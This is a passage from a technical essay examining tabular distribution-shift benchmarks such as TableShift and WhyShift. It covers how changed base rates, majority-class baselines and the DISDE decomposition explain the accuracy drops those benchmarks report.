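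A changed base rate can lower average precision without changing ROC area, because only average precision depends on the base rate. Baygin and colleagues took 100 positives and 100 negatives with artificial scores, then copied each negative until positives made up 1% of the data. ROC area stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354, even though the ranking was exactly as good as before. An average precision of 0.354 is still far better than chance, since a random ranking would score about 0.01 on the same data.

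In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulated classifiers to test whether the precision-recall area could be adjusted for the base rate. They tried subtracting the base rate, dividing by it, and rescaling. None of these adjustments made scores comparable between datasets, because the effect of the base rate depends on the classifier. For people who care mainly about the highest-scoring cases, Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring only the part of the ROC curve where the model flags few negatives. Van Calster and colleagues reject such partial areas because the cut-off has no basis in the costs of a decision.

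*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) found 424 papers claiming that precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data, 167 of which cited nothing in support. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues prove in it that swapping a negative with the positive ranked just below it raises ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises precision-recall area more near the top. They therefore recommend precision-recall area for tasks such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, and ROC area when nobody yet knows how people will use the model.

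Someone choosing between two models for one population may have good reason to care most about the top of the ranking, and so to use precision-recall area. That metric is easier to rule out for a distribution-shift benchmark, which compares the same model on two populations, since it can change just because the base rate has. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a rare heart condition, uses average precision to choose between models but warns against comparing it between datasets with different base rates.

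ROC area also has a serious weakness, because it ignores whether the probabilities are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave its ROC area unchanged, even though the probabilities would then be so low that women at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery. They recommend reporting ROC area together with a calibration plot and net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by their relative harm. Net benefit depends on the base rate too. If one wasted call cancelled out the value of one subscriber, the bank's model would have a net benefit of 1.9 per 100 customers in the training months and 5.5 in the held-out months. The bank would gain more from the model in the later months, but only because more of its customers were willing to subscribe.

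## What happens when benchmark splits are chosen for their accuracy gap?

Accuracy usually falls when the rarer outcome becomes more common, so researchers who search for splits with a large accuracy gap will tend to pick splits with changed base rates, even unintentionally. Gardner and colleagues built TableShift partly through such a search. They also published the base rates and scores for every task, so readers can check how much the base rates matter.

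### The tasks and the methods

TableShift has 15 tasks, each with a yes-or-no outcome. Three hold out a region and one holds out schools. Most of the others hold out a kind of person or patient.

| Task | The model predicts whether | Part held out |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | A person votes for president | Southern states |
| Food stamps | A low-income household with a child gets food stamps | East South Central region |
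| Income | A worker earns at least $56,000 | New England |
| ASSISTments | A pupil answers the next question correctly in an online tutoring system | 10 of about 710 schools |
| College Scorecard | Fewer than half of a college's students finish | Certain types of college, such as art schools |
| Public health insurance | A low-income person has public insurance | Disabled people |
| Unemployment | An adult is unemployed | People without a high-school education |
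| Diabetes | A person has a diabetes diagnosis | Everyone except non-Hispanic white people |
| Hypertension | A person over 50 has high blood pressure | Overweight and obese people |
| Childhood lead | A child has raised blood lead | The poorest households |
| Readmission | A diabetic patient returns to hospital | Patients admitted through the emergency room |
| ICU mortality | An intensive-care patient dies in hospital | Medicare and Medicaid patients |
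| ICU length of stay | An intensive-care patient stays more than three days | Medicare patients |
| Sepsis | Sepsis begins within six hours | Patients in intensive care for more than 47 hours |
| HELOC | A borrower repays a home-equity credit line | Borrowers with an external risk estimate below 63 |

Gardner and colleagues tested 19 methods on these tasks. Four were standard: a multilayer perceptron and three versions of gradient boosting (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). Five were neural networks designed for tables. Two were forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to do well in the worst case, either over distributions close to the training data or over known groups within it (group DRO). Two more applied a similar idea to the outcome classes, to prevent poor performance on the rarer one. The last six were designed to learn patterns that hold across domains,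 such as regions. These six and group DRO need at least two domains in the training partition, which only ten of the tasks have.

For each method and task, the researchers tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation records from the training partition. They did not use the shift partition for tuning. They repeated the search with other random seeds for five methods on three tasks, and the scores changed little.

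### How a search for gaps finds base-rate shifts

For some tasks, Gardner and colleagues started with a split that matched a known practical concern, and kept it if tuned XGBoost and LightGBM models showed an accuracy gap of at least 1%. For tasks with no obvious split, they used earlier research to choose a column, held out each of its values in turn, and kept the split with the largest gap. They continued until they had a realistic split that produced a gap.

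To find a split for the readmission task, the researchers tried holding out various admission sources, of which the hospital records list 21, and chose the emergency room. For sepsis, they had data from two hospitals, but tuned standard models showed no gap when the data was split by hospital, so they split by length of stay instead. The benchmark's 15 gaps therefore leave out the encouraging result that sepsis models worked equally well in a second hospital.

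Choosing splits for their accuracy gap favours those where the base rate changes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model correctly classifies 50% of households that get food stamps and 95% of those that don't, in every region. In the training regions, 20% of households get food stamps, so the model's accuracy is 86%. In three candidate regions to hold out, 10%, 20% and 30% of households get them, so its accuracy is 90.5%, 86% and 81.5%. A researcher looking for the largest fall in accuracy would pick the third region, although the model classifies each group of households equally well in all three.

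Selecting on the gap can still reasonably be defended, because a benchmark for methods that reduce accuracy gaps needs gaps to reduce. Gardner and colleagues also wanted each split to resemble a shift that happens in practice, such as a tutoring company bringing its product to new schools or a survey failing to reach disabled people. TableShift is therefore a sensible place to compare methods on hard cases. But it cannot show how often a change of population harms a model, because the researchers left out splits that did no harm.

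The benchmark's selection criteria also required a statistically significant accuracy gap. In the published figures, the voting task has a gap of 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.6, which narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level.

### What would a model score without using the features?

The next table shows the majority-class predictor's accuracy, calculated from the base rates Gardner and colleagues published for their test sets. The last column gives the gap they reported for whichever of XGBoost and LightGBM did better on validation records.

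| Task | Base rate, ID | Base rate, OOD | Majority-class accuracy, ID | Majority-class accuracy, OOD | Change in points | Tree model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | 22.4% | 63.6% | 77.6% | 36.4% | −41.2 | −14.5 |
| HELOC | 25.5% | 56.9% | 74.5% | 43.1% | −31.4 | −22.6 |
| ASSISTments | 69.5% | 43.7% | 69.5% | 43.7% | −25.8 | −34.5 |
| College Scorecard | 12.7% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 68.9% | −18.4 | −11.2 |
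| Hypertension | 40.2% | 58.4% | 59.8% | 41.6% | −18.2 | −4.4 |
| Readmission | 41.6% | 49.4% | 58.4% | 50.6% | −7.8 | −5.9 |
| Income | 32.1% | 39.8% | 67.9% | 60.2% | −7.7 | −1.3 |
| Sepsis | 1.2% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 92.5% | −6.3 | −6.1 |
| ICU length of stay | 39.8% | 45.6% | 60.2% | 54.4% | −5.8 | −3.4 |
| Childhood lead | 2.9% | 8.0% | 97.1% | 92.0% | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Voting | 80.4% | 75.4% | 80.4% | 75.4% | −5.0 | −2.6 |
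| Diabetes | 12.7% | 17.4% | 87.3% | 82.6% | −4.7 | −4.5 |
| ICU mortality | 8.5% | 12.4% | 91.5% | 87.6% | −3.9 | −6.3 |
| Food stamps | 19.1% | 22.0% | 80.9% | 78.0% | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Unemployment | 3.4% | 5.2% | 96.6% | 94.8% | −1.8 | −1.3 |

The predictor loses accuracy in all 15 tasks, whereas it gained accuracy in four of the seven splits that Singh and colleagues made. If each base rate were equally likely to move in either direction, accuracy would fall in all 15 tasks about once in 33,000 tries. The tasks are not fully independent, since several come from the same surveys or hospital records, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

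Selecting splits for their accuracy gap could make the rarer outcome more common in the test group, but so could the choice of which people to hold out. Poor children are more likely to have raised blood lead, and overweight people are more likely to have high blood pressure. If a model is trained on a better-off or healthier group and tested on a worse-off one, the rarer outcome will usually be more common in the test group even if nobody searched for a large accuracy gap. The published results don't show how much each explanation contributed.

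In 12 tasks, the majority-class predictor loses more accuracy than the tuned tree model. The base rate may still explain only part of the tree model's loss, because its effect depends on how well the model recognises each outcome, and Gardner and colleagues report only overall accuracy. But their figures can be used to calculate an upper limit on that effect. A fixed model makes the most extra errors if all its mistakes are on the outcome that has become more common, and its error rate then grows in proportion to that outcome's share.

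On ASSISTments, LightGBM was wrong on 6.4% of the ID test records and 40.9% of the OOD records. The share of incorrect answers rose 1.85-fold, from 30.5% to 56.3%. If the model's error rates on correct and incorrect answers had each stayed the same, it would have been wrong on at most 11.8% of the OOD records. At least 29 points of the 34.5-point gap must therefore come from worse performance in the new schools. By the same reasoning, at least three points of the gap on College Scorecard and at least four on ICU mortality must have a cause other than the base rate. For the other 12 tasks, this limit does not rule out that the change in base rate explains the whole gap.

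### Where most methods matched the majority-class predictor

On four tasks, most methods scored exactly what the majority-class predictor would score, to the tenth of a point, in both test sets.

| Task | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Methods with exactly these scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead | 97.1% | 92.0% | 12 of 12 |
| Sepsis | 98.8% | 92.5% | 11 of 12 |
| HELOC | 74.5% | 43.1% | 8 of 12 |
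| ICU mortality | 91.5% | 87.6% | 11 of 17 |

On eight of the other tasks, at least one method also matches the majority-class predictor. Gardner and colleagues published 237 pairs of ID and OOD scores, and 60 of those pairs match it. A match on both test sets strongly suggests that the model gave everyone, or nearly everyone, the same prediction. The accuracy gap then equals the base-rate shift and doesn't show whether the model's use of the features still works.

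These models may still have learned something. Only 2.9% of children in the ID test set have raised blood lead, so a model could correctly identify some children as ten times as likely as average to have it and still give them a probability below 50%. This would improve a measure of ranking, such as ROC area, but not accuracy at the 50% threshold.

HELOC is harder to excuse because its outcomes are much more evenly balanced. LightGBM, the tree model in the main table, scored 64.7% in the ID test set and 42.1% in the shift partition, so it was less accurate than the majority-class predictor in both. CatBoost scored 72.7% and 58.2%. Gardner and colleagues also define the positive outcome inconsistently, as repayment in one place and as falling at least 90 days behind in another. This doesn't affect the accuracy figures, but it means we can't tell from the base rates which group of borrowers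 repaid more often.

On other tasks, models did much better than the majority-class predictor. On Income, LightGBM's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 80.9%, while the majority-class predictor's fell from 67.9% to 60.2%, so LightGBM's lead grew from 14 percentage points to 21. Even LightGBM's small drop in accuracy may not reflect a loss of robustness. A model that correctly classified 71% of high earners and 87.5% of other workers in every region would have almost exactly these two accuracies, because New England has a higher proportion of high earners.

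On Hypertension, LightGBM fell from 67.8% to 63.4%, while its lead over always predicting "no" grew from 8 points to nearly 22. That lead overstates how well LightGBM did, because most people in the shift partition have high blood pressure. Always predicting "yes" there would score 58.4%, only 5 points below LightGBM. The most common outcome also changes between the two partitions on HELOC, ASSISTments and public health insurance. The best method on ASSISTments scored 59.2% in the new schools, where always predicting that the student answers incorrectly would score 56.3%.

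### Did the robustness methods reduce the gaps?

Gardner and colleagues found that no method consistently beat standard gradient boosting. CatBoost averaged 99.4% of the best OOD accuracy achieved on each task, and the next best method averaged 96.8%. Much of that difference comes from HELOC, where CatBoost was one of the few methods that did not simply predict the majority class.

They also found weak evidence that some robustness methods narrow the gap by lowering ID accuracy rather than raising OOD accuracy. The published averages seem to support this. Across the tasks with several training domains, the average gap is 7.1 points for the multilayer perceptron and 4.1 for group DRO.

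The two averages cover different tasks. Group DRO and the six methods that learn across domains were not run on ASSISTments, because training with about 700 schools as separate domains was impractical. The perceptron was run on it and lost 35 points. The table compares three methods on the nine tasks all three completed.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy | Average gap in points |
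|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | −3.5 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 83.5% | 79.5% | −4.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | −4.1 |

When compared on equal terms, group DRO no longer has a smaller gap than the ordinary perceptron, which it uses as its underlying network. The other six methods have average gaps of 4.6 to 6.6 points on these tasks, so none of them has a smaller gap than the perceptron either. This leaves little evidence that these methods reduce gaps.

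The two methods meant to handle label shift did not close the gaps, and they often lowered accuracy in both partitions. On public health insurance, the accuracy of group DRO with the two outcomes as its groups fell from 77.6% to 36.4%, the same figures as for the majority-class predictor. These results are surprising at first, because a model that neglects neither outcome should be less sensitive to the base rate.

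The tuning procedure may partly explain the results. Choosing settings by ID accuracy favours those that make a model predict the common outcome more often, because finding more of the rare cases by misclassifying more of the common ones usually lowers overall accuracy. The search could therefore have discarded the settings under which these methods work as intended. Tuning them on balanced accuracy would test this explanation.

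### What the correlations can and cannot show

Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between ID and OOD accuracy across all tasks and methods, and conclude that improving a model's ID accuracy is likely to improve its OOD accuracy. But the majority-class predictor's two scores have a correlation of about 0.84 across the 15 tasks, so a correlation this strong can appear even if no model has learned anything. The majority-class predictor's accuracy is high in both partitions when the outcome is rare, as in sepsis and unemployment, and lower in both when the outcomes are more balanced.

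Testing the conclusion requires comparing methods on the same task, and these comparisons give mixed results. On College Scorecard, CatBoost has the highest accuracy in both partitions, and the method with the lowest ID accuracy ties for the lowest OOD accuracy. On HELOC, the network with the highest ID accuracy, 74.8%, has an OOD accuracy of 43.1%, 15 points below CatBoost, whose ID accuracy was slightly lower. Childhood lead provides no evidence either way because all 12 methods have the same scores.

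Gardner and colleagues' other main correlation, about 0.7, is between the accuracy gap and the change in base rate, which they measure as the squared difference between the two base rates. For the majority-class predictor, the same calculation gives 0.97, because its accuracy gap is the unsquared difference. Using accuracy therefore builds in some correlation. The reported correlation supports their warning that base rates matter for interpreting tabular shifts, but it does not show that a changed base rate makes models worse at recognising either outcome.

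Gardner and colleagues also report that ID accuracy and the squared base-rate difference together explain more than 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with their tables, where an ordinary regression on CatBoost's 15 pairs of scores explains about 74%. The figure reaches 99% only if one measures variation from zero instead of from the average score, as some statistical software does when a regression has no constant term. This seems the most likely explanation, although they pooled all the methods, so the figures need not match exactly. For the majority-class predictor, which ignores the features, the ordinary regression explains 98%, so base rates account for much less of the variation in a good model's scores than in that predictor's.

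The paper has smaller inconsistencies. It gives the correlation with the gap as 0.70, 0.71 and 0.73 in different places, and the share of variance explained as 99.3% and 99.6%. *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* (Gardner, 2024) repeats 0.70, 0.73 and 99.3% in its figure captions. One table also appears to swap the squared base-rate differences for diabetes and hypertension. Swapping them back hardly changes the correlation for the tree models, because their gaps on the two tasks are almost equal.

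### A measure of conditional shift that never sees the outcomes

Gardner and colleagues also tried to measure covariate shift and conditional shift, which they call concept shift. Neither measure had a clear relationship with the accuracy gap. For conditional shift, they trained a multilayer perceptron on the training partition and ran it on the features of the test records from each part. They then compared the parts by the averages of the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and by how the activations vary together.

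This calculation does not use the outcomes of the test records. Reversing every outcome in the shift partition would change P(y|x) drastically but leave the features, the activations and the measure unchanged. The measure can therefore detect a change in P(x) that the network responds to, but not a change in P(y|x). Detecting a change in P(y|x) requires outcomes from both parts, which the WhyShift benchmark uses.

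The measure has a correlation of 0.99 with Gardner and colleagues' measure of covariate shift. From this, they tentatively suggest that covariate shift, more than conditional shift, drives the gaps that in-distribution accuracy and base rates leave unexplained. This doesn't follow, because both measures track change in the features and could agree closely however much P(y|x) had changed.

The 0.99 correlation between the two measures comes from only two of the 15 tasks. The two intensive-care tasks have values above 40 billion on both measures, while no other task exceeds 14 million on either. Across the other 13 tasks, the correlation is about −0.13.

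Gardner and colleagues call the finding exploratory and the measures approximations. They note that such measures cannot show that a particular kind of shift caused a change in performance. They also limit their conclusions to shifts similar to those in the benchmark.

### How researchers used these tasks in 2026

Researchers still use the benchmark to test new models, but they don't always measure accuracy. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine large pretrained models, including several versions of TabPFN, on HELOC, childhood lead and voting. The gaps in ROC area ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 and were largest on childhood lead, followed by HELOC and then voting. The order was different for accuracy, where most methods lost 31 points on HELOC and about 5 on childhood lead.

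This difference suggests that much of the large fall on HELOC comes from the base rate and the 50% threshold. The models' ability to rank borrowers declined much less. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts*, which turns each record into an image before classifying it, found a similar contrast, with ROC area falling by about 0.05 to 0.10 on HELOC and hardly changing on voting.

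Gardner and colleagues split HELOC by an external company's estimate of each borrower's risk, which directly changes the mix of borrowers, although both studies list "label distribution" as the variable that defines the split. Loza and colleagues conclude that one model, Mitra, is especially sensitive to label shift because its ROC area fell most on HELOC. But pure label shift would not lower ROC area except by chance. A real fall would be evidence of some other change, so the result is a poor reason to avoid Mitra wherever base rates differ.

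Chance is also a serious problem on HELOC, because the ID test set has only 278 records. A ROC area of about 0.72 on a sample of this size and class balance has a standard error of nearly 0.04, so some of the reported gaps could be noise. Repeating the runs with five random seeds would not reveal this.

Another reason the voting results are hard to compare with the original ones is that the 2026 studies evidently selected survey records differently. Both list 37,548 training records, about nine times the 4,159 that Gardner and colleagues used, although the task name and southern hold-out are the same.

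Accuracy gaps from the original study also serve as a standard for judging other methods. In *TabMF*, Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) summarise a whole dataset, including its outcomes, as a list of numbers. For nine TableShift tasks, they measured the distance between the summaries of the ID and OOD test sets. They compared this distance with the average accuracy drop across the original study's methods, which they treated as the severity of the shift. Distances from both versions of their system ranked the tasks in nearly the same order as the accuracy drops, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.92.

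On HELOC, however, the average drop of 28 points comes mostly from models that gave every borrower the same prediction. Ranking all 15 tasks only by the size of their base-rate shift gives a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the average drop. Kamel and colleagues used only nine of these tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a summary that captured little more than the change in outcome rates might also do well on their test. Comparing their system with the base-rate difference alone on the same nine tasks would show how much more it detects.

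## Is the drop due to the base rate, the mix of people, or the link between features and outcome?

A difference in base rate always comes from a change in the mix of people, in the link between features and outcome, or both. One region may have fewer high earners than another because fewer of its workers hold well-paid jobs, or because the same jobs pay less there. The distinction matters when repairing a model. If only the mix of people has changed, refitting the model with more weight on the kinds of people who are common in the new place may be enough. If the link between features and outcome has changed, the old data may be of little use, and the repair will probably require collecting more.

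### Splitting a base-rate difference in two

Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of records with features x in the training and shift partitions, and let p(1|x) and q(1|x) be the chance of a positive outcome for those records. Each base rate is the average of these chances, weighted by the shares. If π is the base rate in the training partition and π′ the one in the shift partition, then

π′ − π = Σ [q(x) − p(x)]·p(1|x) + Σ q(x)·[q(1|x) − p(1|x)].

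The first sum is the effect of the changed mix of people, the second is the effect of the changed link, and together they equal the difference exactly. The only requirement is that every kind of person in the shift partition also occurs in training, since otherwise p(1|x) is undefined.

Suppose workers differ only in whether they are graduates. The table compares a training region with three other regions, each with a base rate 20 points lower. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that predicts a high income for every graduate and nobody else.

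| Region | Graduates | High earners among graduates | High earners among others | Base rate | Effect of mix | Effect of link | Accuracy of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60% | 70% | 20% | 50% | | | 74% |
| A | 20% | 70% | 20% | 30% | −20 | 0 | 78% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 15% | 30% | 0 | −20 | 58% |
| C | 40% | 45% | 20% | 30% | −10 | −10 | 66% |

The base rate falls equally in all three regions, but the rule gains four points in A and loses 16 in B. Either cause can therefore produce the same base-rate shift. The causes can also cancel out. If the share of graduates rose to 80% while the share of high earners fell by ten points in both groups, the base rate would stay at 50%.

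When both the mix and the link change, the share of the difference assigned to each depends on the order of calculation. In region C, using the old rates for the change in mix and the new mix for the change in link gives ten points each. Using the new rates and the old mix instead gives five points for the mix and 15 for the link. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955), avoided choosing an order by weighting each change by the average of the two populations, which here gives 7.5 and 12.5. Anyone who reports that "half" of a difference comes from the mix should therefore say which formula they used.

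Neither sum isolates label shift. In the ten-loan table, the regions differ only by label shift, yet the formula assigns a quarter of the 16.7-point fall in repayment to the mix of incomes and three quarters to the link. In *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) also created pure label shift, using real images and product reviews, by putting different proportions of each class in the two parts of the data. Their tests detected changes in both P(x) and P(y|x), but not in P(x|y).

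### How DISDE divides a fall in accuracy

The mix and the link contribute equally to Region C's lower base rate, but they may not contribute equally to the model's errors, so decomposing the base rate is not enough. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) that decomposes the change in error directly.

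With dozens of features, few people in one partition have an exact match in the other. DISDE therefore compares the partitions on a "shared distribution", which gives most weight to the kinds of people common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x)·q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

The calculation takes four steps.

1. Measure the model's error on unseen records from each partition. For the graduate rule, it is 26% in the training region and 34% in C.
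2. Pool the features from both partitions and fit a second classifier that predicts which partition a record came from. In an even pool, 40% of the graduates and 60% of the others would come from C. If the pool is uneven, a standard correction adjusts the probabilities.
3. Weight each training record by its estimated probability of coming from the shift partition, and each shift record by its probability of coming from training. In this example, graduates then make up half of both weighted samples.
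4. Measure the error again with these weights, which gives 25% for the training records and 37.5% for those from C.

The differences between successive errors are the three terms.

| Change | Error before | Error after | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training mix to the shared mix, with the old link | 26% | 25% | −1 |
| From the old link to the new one, with the shared mix | 25% | 37.5% | +12.5 |
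| From the shared mix to C's mix, with the new link | 37.5% | 34% | −3.5 |
| Total | 26% | 34% | +8 |

The change in the link between features and outcome added 12.5 points of error, and the change in the mix of people removed 4.5, for a net increase of 8 points. The link therefore accounts for 156% of the net increase, which is more than 100% because the change in the mix reduced error.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on cases where they already knew much of the reason for the drop. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and deliberately left out education. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people with the same recorded features should have a different chance of being employed in the two states. Accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to the link between features and outcome, and 0.8 and 1.4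 points to the two mix terms, with standard errors of about one point or less. After they added education and refitted the model in West Virginia, it scored 70% in Maryland as well.

This also shows that "conditional shift" depends partly on which features the table records. If the table omits education, the link between the recorded features and employment could differ between two states even if education relates to employment in the same way in both.

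In two other tests, they trained models on samples with too many people aged 25 or under and applied them to the general population. When the sample contained only young people, DISDE attributed 17.2 of the 17.4 lost points to the third term, which suggests that collecting data on older people would help. When older people were present but scarce, the first term grew to 2.0 points, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Oddly, a model refitted on new data from all ages reached only 73%, so the two tests may have differed in some other way.

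### What if the partitions don't overlap?

DISDE is not valid if no kind of person occurs in both partitions. This can easily happen by accident in a benchmark if the splitting attribute stays among the features. The second classifier can then identify every record's partition from that column alone, and there is no shared distribution to compare. With Mexico's urban flag as a feature, for example, no rural household would match an urban one.

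Removing the urban/rural flag restores some overlap but changes what DISDE measures. If urban and rural households with otherwise identical features have different chances of being poor, DISDE then counts that difference as a change in the link between features and outcome.

When two partitions overlap only partly, the data cannot show whether the link is the same for people who appear in only one of them. The model trained only on young people had no data on the employment of 40-year-olds, so there was no way to test whether a link learned from older people in the training population would have held elsewhere. DISDE still attributes the errors on older people to the mix. This is sensible, since the remedy is to collect data on them, but it does not show that the link stayed the same. A small link term is evidence of a stable link only for the people the two partitions share.

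The method also requires a score that averages over individual records, such as accuracy or the Brier score, so it does not directly apply to F1 or to accuracy in the worst-off group. The second classifier limits how accurate the weights can be, and there is no settled best method for building that classifier.

### What WhyShift found

The largest application of DISDE to tables is the WhyShift benchmark. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, though a revised version by the same group, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023), gives the number as 60,000. The benchmark concentrates on seven settings, six of them natural. In the seventh, younger Californians make up 80% of the training records and 20% of the test records.

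The table shows how much XGBoost's accuracy falls and what share of that fall DISDE attributes to changes in the link between features and outcome. The last two columns convert that share into percentage points.

| Training and test data | Outcome | Fall in points | Share due to link | Points due to link | Points due to mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 | 1.1 |
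| Mississippi to Hawaii | Same address as a year ago | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 | 0 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| California to Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| New York State, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Younger to older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0 | 11.2 |

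The shares of the drop can mislead if they are reported without the drops in percentage points. Judging by the shares, the accident setting looks like a case of conditional shift and the New York setting looks like a case of covariate shift, yet the changed mix lowers accuracy more in the accident setting. The shares are also uncertain. If the link term for Hawaii had a standard error of one point, as in the Maryland example, its share would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

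Liu and colleagues chose the seven test sets to cover a wide range of conditional shifts, so these shares do not show what is typical. Among pairs that lost more than eight points, they report that the link accounts for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of the drop in 70.2%. In the main text they say there are 169 such pairs, but in the appendix 169 is the total number of pairs in these settings, before any selection. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 169, but they match 41 and 33 out of 47, so probably 47 pairs lost more than eight points. In the introduction they give a different figure, 80%, for the share of pairs in which the link dominates.

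A fuller table in the appendix covers 12 combinations of census task and training state, each tested on 50 other places, for 600 transfers in total. Accuracy fell by more than five points in 283 of them, and a change in the link between features and outcome accounted for over half of the fall in 255 of those (90%). In the other 317 transfers, accuracy fell by five points or less, or rose. For income models trained in California, only 14 of the 50 transfers lost more than five points. The table is strong evidence that a changed link explains most *large* falls between states, but it does not show that the link usually changes enough to cause a large fall.

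Choosing pairs with large drops in performance probably favours conditional shift somewhat, because a change in the link between features and outcome tends to hurt a model fitted to the old link. A change in the mix of people can make prediction easier or harder.

Some splits by place don't fit this pattern. Among accident models trained in Florida or Minnesota, 18 transfers lost more than five points, and the change in the mix accounted for most of the drop in 13 of them. The entry for California must contain an error, because it lists 31 large drops across only 13 test states.

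WhyShift has few splits by time. In New York and California, the mix of people explained most of every large drop after 2010, but the results for both states come from the same insurance task. Maia Polo and colleagues followed the credit records of Brazilians month by month from August 2019 to May 2020. The features drifted from the start, as people's use of credit changed. From February 2020, when the three-month outcome window began to include the pandemic, the share of late payers and the link between the features and late payment also changed more. The researchers suggest that longer payment periods and lower interest rates may explain this. The right remedy for a model could therefore differ between January and March.

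### Puerto Rico and the missing column

Liu and colleagues then looked for the cause of the Puerto Rican drop. They fitted one income model to each place, using DISDE's weights. The people for whom the two models' predictions differed most were mainly college-educated and working full time in fields such as management, business and education. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records from this group to the training data helped more than adding 250 chosen at random.

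Such jobs require communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so the researchers suspected that language mattered. The census survey asks about English proficiency, but the income table omits it. Adding this column cut the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The scores in the published chart differ slightly and give falls of 9.6 and 1.8 points, but those in the first version by Liu and colleagues match the 10.3 and 2.1 figures.

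Adding the same column did not significantly improve results in South Dakota, where the first version reports a fall of 9.9 points, 65% of it due to the link between features and outcome. Few South Dakotans speak English poorly, so the column probably adds little information there. The table still lacks whatever makes incomes differ between California and South Dakota, such as local pay or living costs.

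Adding English proficiency as a feature nearly closed the accuracy gap between California and Puerto Rico, but it did not produce a useful model for Puerto Rico. In this dataset, 41.1% of Californian workers earn more than $50,000, compared with only 10.6% in Puerto Rico. Predicting a low income for everyone is therefore 58.9% accurate in California and 89.4% accurate in Puerto Rico, while XGBoost's accuracy falls from 81.4% to 71.8%. Since XGBoost is wrong about 28.2% of Puerto Ricans and only 10.6% are high earners, it must predict a high income for at least 19% of the low earners. English proficiency raises its accuracy to 79.7%, still almost ten points below predicting a low income for everyone.

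The improvement also doesn't show that language causes the difference in pay. A model trained on data from California can learn that people with poor English seldom earn more than $50,000. It would then predict fewer high earners in Puerto Rico, and nearly any column that lowered its predictions there would have raised its accuracy.

Missing columns are a plausible general explanation for conditional shift in tabular data. An image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, while a row of census data leaves out much of what determines someone's income. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* builds on this idea by converting each row to text for a language model and adding background information about the place, which may make up for some of the missing variables.

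### Which methods did best?

No method did best in every case. The table gives accuracy on the test population for four of the 22 methods. The balanced version of XGBoost discards training records with the more common outcome until both outcomes are equally frequent.

| Test population | Logistic regression | XGBoost | DRO | Balanced XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | 73.2% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 64.9% |
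| Hawaii | 76.9% | 71.2% | 78.4% | 70.3% |
| Bogotá | 73.7% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Louisiana | 66.3% | 70.1% | 60.9% | 68.6% |
| Oregon | 67.7% | 65.4% | 64.0% | 64.4% |
| New York State, 2017 | 66.7% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 70.3% |
| Older Californians | 81.5% | 81.6% | 81.2% | 68.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that rankings depend on the type of shift. Base rates seem to explain some of these changes in ranking. Balancing the Californian income data raises the training base rate from 41% to 50%, further from Puerto Rico's 11%, so the balanced model predictably does worse there.

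DRO's win in Hawaii may not be a sign of robustness either. One DRO variant, designed to ignore outliers, scored 78.6% there with no variation across ten runs, to the nearest tenth of a point. A model that gave everyone the same answer would also show no variation. If that is what happened, the method came first because the share of young adults who had stayed at the same address was slightly higher in Hawaii than in Mississippi.

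Tree-based methods were competitive in six of the seven settings, but their accuracy fell about as much as other methods' did. Their advantage seems to come from fitting the training population better. The fairness methods and most of the other rebalancing methods did about as well as the XGBoost models they modify. Tuning hyperparameters on labelled records from the test population substantially helped both DRO and the tree-based methods. Three ways of tuning them on training data gave similar results to one another.

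Cai and colleagues show that a method can reduce one part of the drop while increasing another. They studied DANN, a neural network that learns to represent both populations in similar ways, on satellite images. Compared with ordinary training, DANN reduced the part due to the mix of represented features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the part due to the link between those features and the outcome rose from zero to 5.3, so the total hardly changed.

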